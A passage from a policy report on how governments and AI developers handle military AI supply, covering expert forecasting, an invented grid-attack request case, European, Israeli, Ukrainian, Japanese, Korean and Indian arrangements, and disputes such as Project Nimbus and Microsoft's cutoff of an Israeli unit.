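Much of the effort of consulting policy experts would be wasted if they couldn't foresee anything. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Famous experts did somewhat worse than obscure ones, so a company that fills its panel with well-known names may be choosing badly.

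Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) studied situations closer to an escalatory decision. They gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including labour disputes and a quarrel between states over a dam, and asked them to pick what the parties had gone on to do. Experts chose correctly 32% of the time and novices 29%, compared with 28% for guessing. In Green's related research, people who acted out the parties' roles predicted about 62% of the decisions. Eight conflicts is a small sample, but a panel that spends half an hour playing the rival's leaders may learn more than one that only discusses them.

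Forecasters can also improve. Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, whose results he and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015). About an hour of training made people roughly 10% more accurate, and the best forecasters stayed well ahead year after year. Most questions were about events less than a year away, as a company's questions would be in a crisis. So a company should record its experts' forecasts and score them. Escalatory decisions will be rare, so it should also have the experts forecast ordinary events, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month.

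Experts can be useful even if they forecast poorly. A lawyer can notice that an order lacks the required approval, and a specialist may know that a radar station draws its power from a neighboring city. Replacing experts with a model would not obviously help, because models' advice in simulated crises changes a lot with the prompt.

### A request to black out a power grid

Suppose a nuclear-armed rival has surrounded an allied island with warships. At 08:00 an American cyber command asks a developer for a model that will write attack code for power-station controls, and for two engineers to help run it. It wants to black out the coastal region from which the rival directs its fleet, and it needs an answer by 20:00. (The case and its figures are invented.)

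A company engineer stationed at the command passes on the request but has no authority to approve it. The company's duty officer calls the command back on a number already on file, because a forged request could be used to steal the model. Attacks on civilian infrastructure are on the company's list of uses that require a review, so nobody has to debate whether to hold one.

By 09:00 four people with clearances are in a secure room: a former cyber operations planner, a specialist on the rival's armed forces, a lawyer and an engineer. A fifth expert stays out, having run the same command until last year.

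At 09:30 each expert on the panel writes down how likely they think various outcomes are. Their estimates of the chance that the rival would attack America's own grid in return range from 20% to 70%. The chief executive should see that whole range, because an average of 45% would make the panel look more certain than it is.

The planner then points out that in December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. If the command needs the power out for several days, it may therefore intend to destroy equipment, which would leave hospitals and water pumps without mains power for much longer. The lawyer says a grid that supplies a naval headquarters may be a lawful target, but only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

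The specialist is more worried about the rival's nuclear forces. James Acton warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that when a state's conventional and nuclear forces share systems, it could mistake an attack on those systems for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. Russia's published policy, for instance, allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate. If the rival's early-warning radars draw power from this grid, a blackout could look like preparation for a first strike.

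At 11:00 the panel calls the command, which confirms in writing that the defence secretary has approved the operation and that its lawyers have reviewed it. The command says it has mapped the lines that feed hospitals but won't share the map. It also won't discuss the radars or how it knows what the fleet is about to do.

| Question | What the company's experts can judge | What only the government knows |
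|---|---|---|
| Is the rival about to attack? | Very little beyond public reports | Intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports |
| Is the operation authorised and lawful? | Which approvals and precautions the law requires | The order itself and the full legal review |
| Could the wrong places lose power? | How often the model makes mistakes, and which kind | The map of the grid and the hospitals on it |
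| How would the rival respond? | Its published doctrine and past behaviour | Private warnings, its current state of alert, any secret talks |
| Is there a better option? | Whether a narrower use of the model would do | Other operations that are ready to go |

By 13:00 the engineer has run the model 40 times on a simulated grid, and it has attacked the wrong substation three times. The plan involves six substations. If errors are independent and occur 7.5% of the time, the chance of hitting at least one wrong substation is 1 − 0.925⁶, or about 37%. Forty trials give only a rough estimate. The true error rate could easily be from 2% to 20%, which would put that chance between 11% and 74%. The command could not have known this when it made its plan, and this is probably the most useful information the company can provide.

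At 15:00 three of the four recommend a smaller offer. The company would let the command use the model to check its own plan for mistakes, such as targeting a power line that also feeds a hospital, but would not supply a model that writes attack code. The specialist dissents in writing and would offer nothing until the government confirms that the radars have a separate power supply. At 16:00 the chief executive accepts the majority's offer, on the condition that the government confirms this. By 16:30 the command has the answer and the error rate, which leaves it three and a half hours to accept, ask another supplier or use its own hackers.

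The elected government has to decide whether the island is worth a war. The panel doesn't make that judgement, and it has no intelligence on the fleet. The company decides only what it will add to the operation, and it might decide wrongly. If the fleet attacks that night, people may die because the command lacked the better tool. The company should therefore keep the estimates, the dissent and the chief executive's reasons on a classified system where an inspector general can read them.

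## How do Britain, France, Germany and the EU arrange the relationship?

The contracts and court cases of 2026 were mostly American. Britain, France and Germany also buy AI for their armed forces, but they depend more on foreign companies and have different powers over their suppliers. Resilience Media found no European equivalent of the Pentagon's public break with Anthropic. European courts have therefore not ruled on what a developer may refuse, and how the law would apply in such a dispute is still largely a matter of interpretation.

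### Britain

Palantir is probably the best-known AI supplier to Britain's Ministry of Defence. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry gave the company a £240 million contract without competition in December 2025. *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026) counts at least £992 million that the British government as a whole had spent or agreed to spend with Palantir. Rosen points out that the ministry also gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. A British officer may therefore be using Claude on terms that Anthropic and Palantir settled between themselves.

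Britain's main rules on using military AI come from the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive usually called JSP 936. It requires "meaningful human control" but doesn't list permitted or forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks almost any system could be acceptable if people build and use it properly. Staff rate the ethical risk of each use, assuming the planned safeguards work. The riskiest uses go for approval to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers, while individual services and departments can approve low-risk ones.

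JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because it also covers software that only gives advice, such as a model that proposes courses of action to a commander. It recommends that staff identify sources of information besides the model and where those sources came from. That might catch an outdated record like the one that apparently put the Minab school on a target list. But the ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", so British forces probably don't follow all of it yet.

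The directive also requires a company that builds on someone else's software to give "compelling arguments" that the result is still trustworthy. If the AI comes from abroad, a British official must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This would be hard to do properly for Claude, since neither Palantir nor the ministry saw how Anthropic trained it.

Most of the oversight is internal. Each part of the Ministry of Defence has a senior officer responsible for its AI and reports every year on whether it has followed the ethical principles. The ministry's ethics panel, described in its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), only advises. Parliament can question ministers, but it needs the facts to do so. Amin reports that the ministry did not publish the £240 million contract within the 90 days the law allows or give a legal reason for withholding it, and that it later blamed an administrative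 error.

A different department runs the AI Security Institute, whose researchers test developers' models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The institute depends on developers' cooperation, since no law requires them to submit a model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) proposes sharing more technical information with the institute and mentions defence and security as a possible area for joint work. But it is "voluntary, not legally binding" and does not affect future purchases. Britain made similar agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, and with Google DeepMind in December (DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, 2025).

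The institute is separate from the buyers and has no military programme to defend, so it has little reason to play down a model's faults. However, it can't stop the Ministry of Defence from using a model that did badly in testing.

### France

France has a large developer of its own, Mistral, and a state agency, AMIAD, set up in 2024, that builds military AI itself. AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* describes the agency as a digital arsenal that coordinates all the defence ministry's AI projects and designs and deploys systems for the forces.

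AMIAD signed a first memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, which the French Ministry of the Armed Forces called a step towards a strategic partnership. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It opens Mistral's models to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, though nothing public suggests that the commission uses the models for that work. Marchandon (2026) reports in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the models run on French infrastructure. AMIAD and Mistral also work together on robotics and embedded systems (software that runs inside a device such as a drone), according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense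 is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

Mistral may have negotiated limits on military use, but none have become public. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, seems to have little interest in them. When Pope Leo XIV called for AI disarmament, Mensch replied that while adversaries are threatening, "we do need to have our own capabilities" (TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026)).

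The French state has set some limits itself. In 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that act entirely outside the chain of command but accepted partly autonomous ones whose goals and limits a commander sets. These are policies, so a later government could change them without parliament's approval.

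Outside control of the French government is fairly weak. It must tell parliament within three days of sending forces into action abroad, but needs parliament's approval only after four months. AMIAD supervises projects that it also builds, which makes it a poor judge of its own mistakes. But Mistral's logs are on the state's own machines, which would help a French inspector who wanted to examine them.

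### Germany

Germany's best-known military AI company, Helsing, started in Munich in 2021. It makes software for fighter jets and drones, as well as its own attack drone, the HX-2. TNW reports that Mistral has been developing defence models with Helsing since early 2025. Because Helsing builds its products for specific military uses, it has less need for a usage policy than Mistral.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has more control over the armed forces than its British or French counterparts. In 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that it must approve armed missions abroad, normally in advance. The defence ministry also submits every contract worth €25 million or more to the parliament's budget committee, so members can question a large AI purchase before the contract is signed. The defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and a parliamentary commissioner hears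 soldiers' complaints. But a software licence may well cost less than €25 million, and approving a mission doesn't give members any say over which AI model the armed forces use to plan it.

Dozens of German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes only. These clauses matter to AI developers because universities train their researchers and supply many of their methods. The clauses are less effective for AI than for explosives, since a method for reading satellite images of crops also works on images of tanks. Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024, in a law that also obliges universities to work with the armed forces if the state government finds that national security requires it. No German law demands as much of AI companies in peacetime.

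### Can these states compel supply?

All three countries have emergency powers over companies, though they wrote them with fuel, lorries and factories in mind.

| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Defence Code, revised in 2023 | Economic Security Act of 1965 |
| When it applies | An emergency, including war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security | A present or foreseeable threat to the country's essential activities, people, territory or institutions, or a need to honour defence commitments | A state of defence or tension, or when the Bundestag specifically agrees |
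| Who decides | Ministers, but Parliament must approve within seven days | The cabinet, by decree | Mainly the Bundestag, with a two-thirds majority for a state of tension |
| What the state can demand | Property, and almost anything an Act of Parliament could order | Goods, services and the work of people and companies | Production and delivery of goods, and some services |

France probably has the most usable requisition powers, because the government can use them when a threat is merely foreseeable and the law expressly covers services. In March 2024 the defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, warned arms makers that he might requisition their output if they did not speed up production. He was talking about missiles, but the same law could apply to an AI developer.

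British ministers can requisition property with or without compensation under *Scope of emergency regulations*, a section of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. But the act requires each measure to be proportionate and compatible with human rights, and emergency regulations lapse after 30 days. The government's defence review concluded in 2025 that existing law was not flexible enough to prepare for war and recommended a defence readiness bill with powers to mobilise industry. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that ministers accepted the recommendation and first promised the bill for early 2026, but had not introduced it by July.

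None of these laws makes clear whether a government could make a developer retrain a model, and the Defense Production Act in the United States is unclear on the same point. France already runs Mistral's current models on its own machines, so it would gain little from requisitioning a copy and more from requiring the company's engineers to keep improving the models.

Foreign developers are much harder to compel. Germany could give orders to an American company's office in Munich, but the people who can retrain the model probably work in San Francisco, and US export controls might forbid them to comply. European governments therefore have the least power over the American companies they would find hardest to replace. They have the most power over domestic companies that already want to supply them.

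### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes the most duties on the riskiest AI systems. It does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a company. The exemption probably mentions companies because of *Privacy International* (2020), in which the EU's Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to telecommunications companies that had to give customers' data to British intelligence agencies. A similar ruling on AI suppliers could have brought much military work under the act.

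The word "exclusively" matters for general-purpose AI. Suppose Mistral sells one model to the public, the police and the army:

- Because the model is on sale to civilians, Mistral owes the EU the act's duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation. For the most powerful models it must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.
- The army may use that same model for planning an attack, and the act does not regulate this use.
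- If Mistral builds a targeting system only for the army, the system is outside the act.
- If the army lends that system to the police to search for a suspect, even for a week, it comes under the act for that purpose.

The act's preamble explains the last two cases. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s AI Blind Spot* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic in saying that the EU has no mechanism for military systems that move into civilian use. Enforcement would be a reasonable concern, because a regulator that never sees the military system may not notice when the police start using it. The foundation's proposal that the EU track such systems through their whole life would help.

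An army benefits somewhat from the duties a developer owes on the civilian market, since it can read the documentation and rely partly on the tests. But the test results may not hold for a special version that refuses fewer requests. The act also does not make clear whether the developer of a model trained only for an army would owe any of these duties, because the exclusion applies to AI "systems" and the duties concern "models". It would be odd for the act to cover the model but nothing built from it.

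The EU limits military AI through its spending. The European Defence Fund, which pays for research and development, cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. Governments can still build such weapons with their own money.

NATO has no power to regulate suppliers. In 2021 its members adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. Governability means, among other things, that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. NATO's review board for data and AI has been working on a certification standard to make it easier to check whether systems follow the principles, and the British Ministry of Defence supports the standard. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in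 Defence* (2025) covers similar topics for EU members, but it is a non-binding white paper.

These principles guide governments but don't settle what a company may refuse. The United States also adopted NATO's principles, but they played no visible part in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Could Anthropic's dispute happen in Europe?

Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a dispute like Anthropic's could not happen in the same way in Europe. A European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to". Constantin is right about the regulator, since the AI Act excludes purely military uses. But Anthropic had no AI regulator to appeal to either. It went to court over an official finding against it, and European governments can make such findings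 too.

Britain has the closest equivalent to the American designation. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a public body must exclude a supplier from a type of contract if it determines that the supplier "poses a threat to the national security of the United Kingdom" and would pose one in contracts of that type. Ministers can also put a company on a central debarment list. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs*, thinks this gives the government very wide discretion, which it might use on "tenuous grounds". The UK government's *Exclusions Annex 2 National Security Grounds* confirms that the rules apply to certain defence contracts.

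A debarred company has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the list must specify which types of contract it covers, according to DLA Piper (2024), another law firm. Debarment is therefore narrower than Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. But the company might not learn the whole case against it, because a court can exclude the company's side while hearing sensitive evidence, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance*.

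Britain may soon have a more secretive power over suppliers. In August 2026 ministers proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would let them order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a particular supplier. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order and could bar the recipient from discussing it. The government says the power is meant for suppliers with ties to hostile states. American legislators had similar fears in 2010 when they passed one of the laws that Hegseth later used against Anthropic. A developer that lost customers through a secret order might never learn that there was an order to challenge.

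Under the EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement, member states can also turn away a supplier that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State", and they may rely on secret evidence. The supplier can ask a national court to review the decision. A ministry might well argue that a developer which reserves the right to forbid lawful operations is unreliable in this sense.

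European companies also have ways to challenge retaliation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' freedom of expression, and English courts can strike down official decisions made for an improper purpose. In *R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK* (1988), a London council had boycotted Shell because of its group's lawful business in South Africa under apartheid. The court held the boycott unlawful because the council was partly trying to force Shell to change its policy. If a ministry blacklisted a developer to make it drop its limits, the developer could rely on this case. It might still lose, because judges would probably defer more to a defence secretary on national security than they did to a borough council on foreign policy.

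A dispute over surveillance like Anthropic's might be less likely to begin in Europe. Anthropic wanted its ban partly because American agencies can buy data about citizens without a warrant. In Britain, the intelligence agencies need authorisation, normally approved by a judge, to keep large personal datasets, including ones they have bought. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that German intelligence must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad, whom the American contracts left unprotected. In 2023 it struck down state laws on police data analysis, including the one in Hesse, where the police used Palantir's software. A developer has less reason to write a limit into its contract where the courts already enforce something similar. None of this would prevent a dispute over autonomous weapons, which European law addresses little more than American law does.

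### Depending on American models

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with other American developers, but a European ministry would have to choose between another American supplier and a weaker domestic one. A decision in Washington can also cut off the ministry's supply. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls the dispute "a hammer blow to the trustworthiness of US technology". Rosen adds that allies who had built Claude into shared platforms did not know whether they could keep using it, or who would pay to remove it. The export controls on Anthropic's best models in June then showed how quickly foreigners can lose access.

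Dependence may also discourage governments from speaking out. The Böll Foundation attributes their near silence about the dispute partly to fear of damaging the NATO alliance, and notes that the United States is promoting exports of complete American AI packages to its allies. The European Policy Centre's *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* argues that the precedent endangers European security. A government that relies on American missiles and satellites as well as American models may prefer to raise that concern in private, so its silence is weak evidence that it agrees with the Pentagon.

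Britain is trying to make its AI suppliers easier to replace. On 2 December 2026 it announced a £3.1 million contract for the British company Arondite to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems underneath (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). Another company, Doubleword, will run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure. No foreign supplier can withdraw these models, but many of the best ones are Chinese, which raises other security concerns.

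An example with invented figures shows the value of being able to switch models quickly. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a month to a ministry and a domestic one 8. Over a year, the American model is worth 120 if the ministry keeps access to it, and the domestic one 96. If the ministry loses the American model at the start of the year, it gets only 3 a month until it has switched to the domestic one. If switching takes six months, the year's total falls to 66, so the American model is the better choice as long as the chance of losing it is below 44%. If switching takes one month, the total is 91 and the limit rises to 83%. However, a ministry might well lose access during a crisis, when each month matters far more, so it should accept a much lower risk than these figures suggest.

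France is doing more up front to secure its independence by running a domestic model on its own machines. The EU encourages this approach through SAFE, its €150 billion programme of defence loans from 2025, which requires that suppliers of advanced equipment, including military AI, be free to change the design without restrictions from outside countries. This resembles the American rule against suppliers who can disable a system, except that the EU is mainly guarding against foreign governments and companies. Germany has taken a middle course in cloud computing. In 2025 the armed forces' IT company ordered a Google cloud to run in its own data centres, with no connection to Google's network.

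Even France relies partly on American hardware. Its classified military supercomputer, Asgard, comes from a partnership between France's Orange and America's Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. If the US government cut off supplies, the French forces could keep using the Mistral models they already have, but Mistral would find it much harder to train better ones.

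## How do Israel, Ukraine, Japan, South Korea and India arrange it, and how do democracies compare?

Much of the evidence about how Israel and Ukraine deal with AI suppliers comes from combat, because both have used AI heavily in war. Japan, South Korea and India have tested their arrangements far less. All five countries rely on American companies for some of their models, cloud computing or chips.

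### Israel and Project Nimbus

The Israeli army builds its most sensitive AI itself. One of its systems, Lavender, scored people in Gaza from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and at one point had flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). One source said staff often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The army says such systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions.

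Foreign companies supply more ordinary services, such as storage, transcription and translation. Fortune reports an Associated Press finding that Israeli military use of commercial AI rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A usage policy that bans only autonomous weapons would not cover these services, even though a mistranslated phone call could help put someone on a target list.

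In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including the military. Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service apply, and these forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply and the government may "make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. Israel keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell what limits they contain.

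Leaked documents investigated by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, including a finalised version of the contract, suggest there are few limits on how Israel may use Google's and Amazon's services. The companies may not restrict or cut off Israel's use, even if Israel breaches their terms or their policies change, and they face heavy penalties for doing so. A finance ministry analysis says Israel may use the services as it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

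This amounts to an "all lawful uses" clause with a ban on withdrawal. The United States began asking for something similar only in June 2026, when NSPM-11 told agencies to avoid suppliers that could disable a system. Israeli officials had feared that foreign courts, employees or shareholders would pressure the companies to leave. That fear is reasonable for a small country at war, but the companies gave up their main way to stop taking part in a serious abuse. The argument that voters should decide is also weaker in Israel than in the United States, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections.

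The documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court makes a company hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code. An American order would require a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one 3,900. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations but did not answer when The Guardian asked whether they had ever used the signal. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless.

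Israel's emergency laws let the government control goods and services and require people to work in essential businesses, but they would hardly apply to engineers in California. The Nimbus contract therefore gives Israel leverage over Google and Amazon that its own laws could not.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft did not win the Nimbus contract, so its ordinary terms continued to apply to the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian reported that from 2022 Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Intelligence sources said the army used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

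Microsoft first looked into the army's use of its products after its employees protested. On 15 May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used Azure or its AI to harm people. But Microsoft (2025) also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. It disclosed that after the Hamas attack it had given Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

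The Guardian published its report on the phone calls on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators searched the company's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. These findings supported parts of the report.

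On 25 September Microsoft told its staff that it had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaching customer privacy. The company had cleared the same customer four months earlier, so it might never have enforced its terms without the leak.

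Microsoft stopped its own contribution within about seven weeks of the report, but this probably did not end the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Amazon would have no right to end its contribution as Microsoft did. EFF, a digital rights group, says neither Google nor Amazon has taken meaningful action over Nimbus.

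Microsoft then investigated its Israeli office, amid concern that managers there had not been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The head of the office and several other managers left in May 2026, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The following month, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, fresh reviews when circumstances change, and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. It also promised to reconsider how it manages security clearances in some countries. This may prove the most useful change, because an employee with an Israeli clearance could know about a misuse and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

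Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, translation and help against cyberattacks. Globes reports that the ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and that both sides want to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Israel does not appear to have punished Microsoft in any other way, whereas the US government tried to ban Anthropic from every federal agency.

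### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has no leading developer of general-purpose AI, but it has combat footage that developers want. Its drones have recorded more than two million hours of it and add over five terabytes a day, according to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026). People have labelled the contents of millions of frames, which makes the footage much more useful for training.

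The government lets companies use this material through Brave1, its defence technology cluster. In 2025 Brave1 started a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Foreign developers use it to test drones and AI in conditions close to combat and hear from frontline users what went wrong, according to CEPA. In January 2026 Brave1 opened the Dataroom, a secure platform for training models on images of drones and other aerial targets. Ukrainian developers must pass a security check before they can use it, according to Digital State UA. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

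On 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered data to allies as well (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026)). Partners can train their models on the footage but can't take it away, and Fedorov said they have no direct access to sensitive information (Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

*Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that a country that hands over its data has nothing left to bargain with, whereas the restriction keeps the data in Kyiv, so partners must keep coming back. They will want new data because Russia changes its tactics, and a model trained on old footage gets worse at recognising current targets. In return, Ukraine hopes for continued American military support, access to advanced technology and faster progress on its own autonomous drones.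 It has also asked Gulf states for money and technology in exchange for help against Iranian drones.

Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that Ukraine can't credibly threaten to withhold the data altogether, because it needs its partners too much. The United States and Israel have combat data of their own, and artificial data are improving. Ukraine's data are most valuable to companies that make vision software for drones. A language model that ranks targets would probably learn more from intelligence reports and commanders' decisions than from video. The Dataroom gives Ukraine some independence but depends on software from Palantir, an American company.

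The war has also made Ukraine willing to automate more. Dozens of AI systems at the front guide drones, navigate without GPS, look for hidden equipment and control "autonomous firing positions". The defence ministry says one company has automated 95% of the process of intercepting an attack drone. Autonomous interception is easier to accept than an autonomous attack on soldiers because the target has no one on board, though a mistake could still bring down a friendly aircraft.

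Under martial law, Ukraine can take property and put private businesses on its territory to work for defence. In November 2022 it seized stakes in five companies, including the engine maker Motor Sich. It could not have done this to SpaceX, which is outside its territory, though its army needed the company's Starlink service just as badly. Parliament still sits, but martial law forbids national elections, so voters can't replace the government that decides how the army uses AI.

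### Japan's guidelines and its reluctant scientists

Japan can cancel an AI weapon before anyone builds it. In June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense, in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), set out how it would do this:

1. Officials ask whether the AI's output affects anything with destructive power. If it doesn't, the project counts as low-risk and the office running it assesses itself.
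2. Otherwise, a legal and policy review checks whether the planned weapon could obey the law of war and would keep an appropriate level of human judgement. If not, the ministry cancels the project.
3. If the project passes, AI specialists review it at several stages for reliability, bias, safety and the operator's ability to control it.

The second step is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which sets no general ban on fully autonomous weapons. Japan's policy rules out lethal weapons that work "completely without human involvement", though the ministry may revise this as international discussions develop. The guidelines are mainly for prototypes, so they would probably not cover a finished chatbot that the armed forces buy for planning. A model that recommends targets to an officer might count as low-risk if it is not connected to the weapon.

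The guidelines are also meant to give companies some certainty about what the state will accept, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). A developer can learn at the start that a project is unacceptable, instead of arguing about it after soldiers depend on the product. But ministry officials do the screening, and The Japan Times reports that they depend on companies to disclose data about their AI.

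For decades, many Japanese academics refused to do military research because the state had mobilised scientists during the Second World War. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's academics, criticised a defence ministry research fund. Universities then made only about ten applications to the fund a year, according to Asia Education Review. In 2022 the council accepted that nobody could draw a clear line between civilian and military technology. Applications from academic institutions rose to 44 in fiscal 2024 and 123 in 2025.

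That is a large change, but Japan has around 800 universities, so most still do not apply. Some applicants may be applying more because they need the money than because they support the purpose. The government plans to set up research bases outside university campuses by fiscal 2030, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026). Separate sites would help objectors avoid the work.

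Japan's power to compel supply is narrow. If the country is under attack, the authorities can requisition supplies and order medical, construction and transport workers to help, but the law does not mention software engineers. The stronger pressure comes from the United States, Japan's main ally. After studying the American use of AI against Iran, a defence ministry official warned that Japanese and American forces would struggle to work together if Japan's could not keep up (Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026)).

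### South Korea's missing defence law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It imposes duties on powerful and high-impact AI, but the bill excluded AI for defence or national security "as defined by Presidential Decree", as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, but South Korea's government can change which systems are excluded without asking parliament to amend the act.

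Five days after the act took effect, 33 members of parliament from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate law on defence AI. They argued that the exclusion left no legal basis for regulating defence AI systematically (MLex, *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea*, 2026). The cabinet had already approved a new assistant minister to oversee the armed forces' adoption of AI (MLex, *South Korea to restructure defense ministry to drive military AI adoption*, 2025). Having one official with an overview should help, but that official is also meant to drive adoption and so will have some reason to overlook problems.

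South Korea has good prospects of supplying its own AI models. In 2025 the government chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build national models with public support. It dropped Naver's team in January 2026, partly because its model reused components from a Chinese one. An army would want to know whose components it was relying on, even if the decision may seem harsh for a civilian chatbot.

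In a 2018 dispute over autonomous weapons, more than 50 foreign researchers threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST because it had opened an AI laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha. They dropped the threat when KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop weapons without meaningful human control.

### India after June 2026

A US export order took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026, and Indian developers lost access to them overnight, as Constantin notes. It isn't publicly known whether the Indian armed forces used either model. But a country that loses its civilian models this way has good reason to keep similar ones out of its command centres, and the episode made an old debate over whether India should train its own models more urgent.

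India had started before the order. In 2024 it approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, and the next year it picked the start-up Sarvam to build a large model. A national model could handle Indian languages well, and no foreign government could withdraw it. But Steckler and Winter-Levy list India among the countries that lack the resources to train and run the most advanced systems alone. India could spend years on a model that still trails the American ones.

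The two sides may be asking for different things. An army doesn't need the world's best model to translate intercepted messages or sort maintenance records, so a weaker Indian model could do that work and serve as a backup for other tasks. Open-weight models would be cheaper, but many of the best are Chinese, and Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020.

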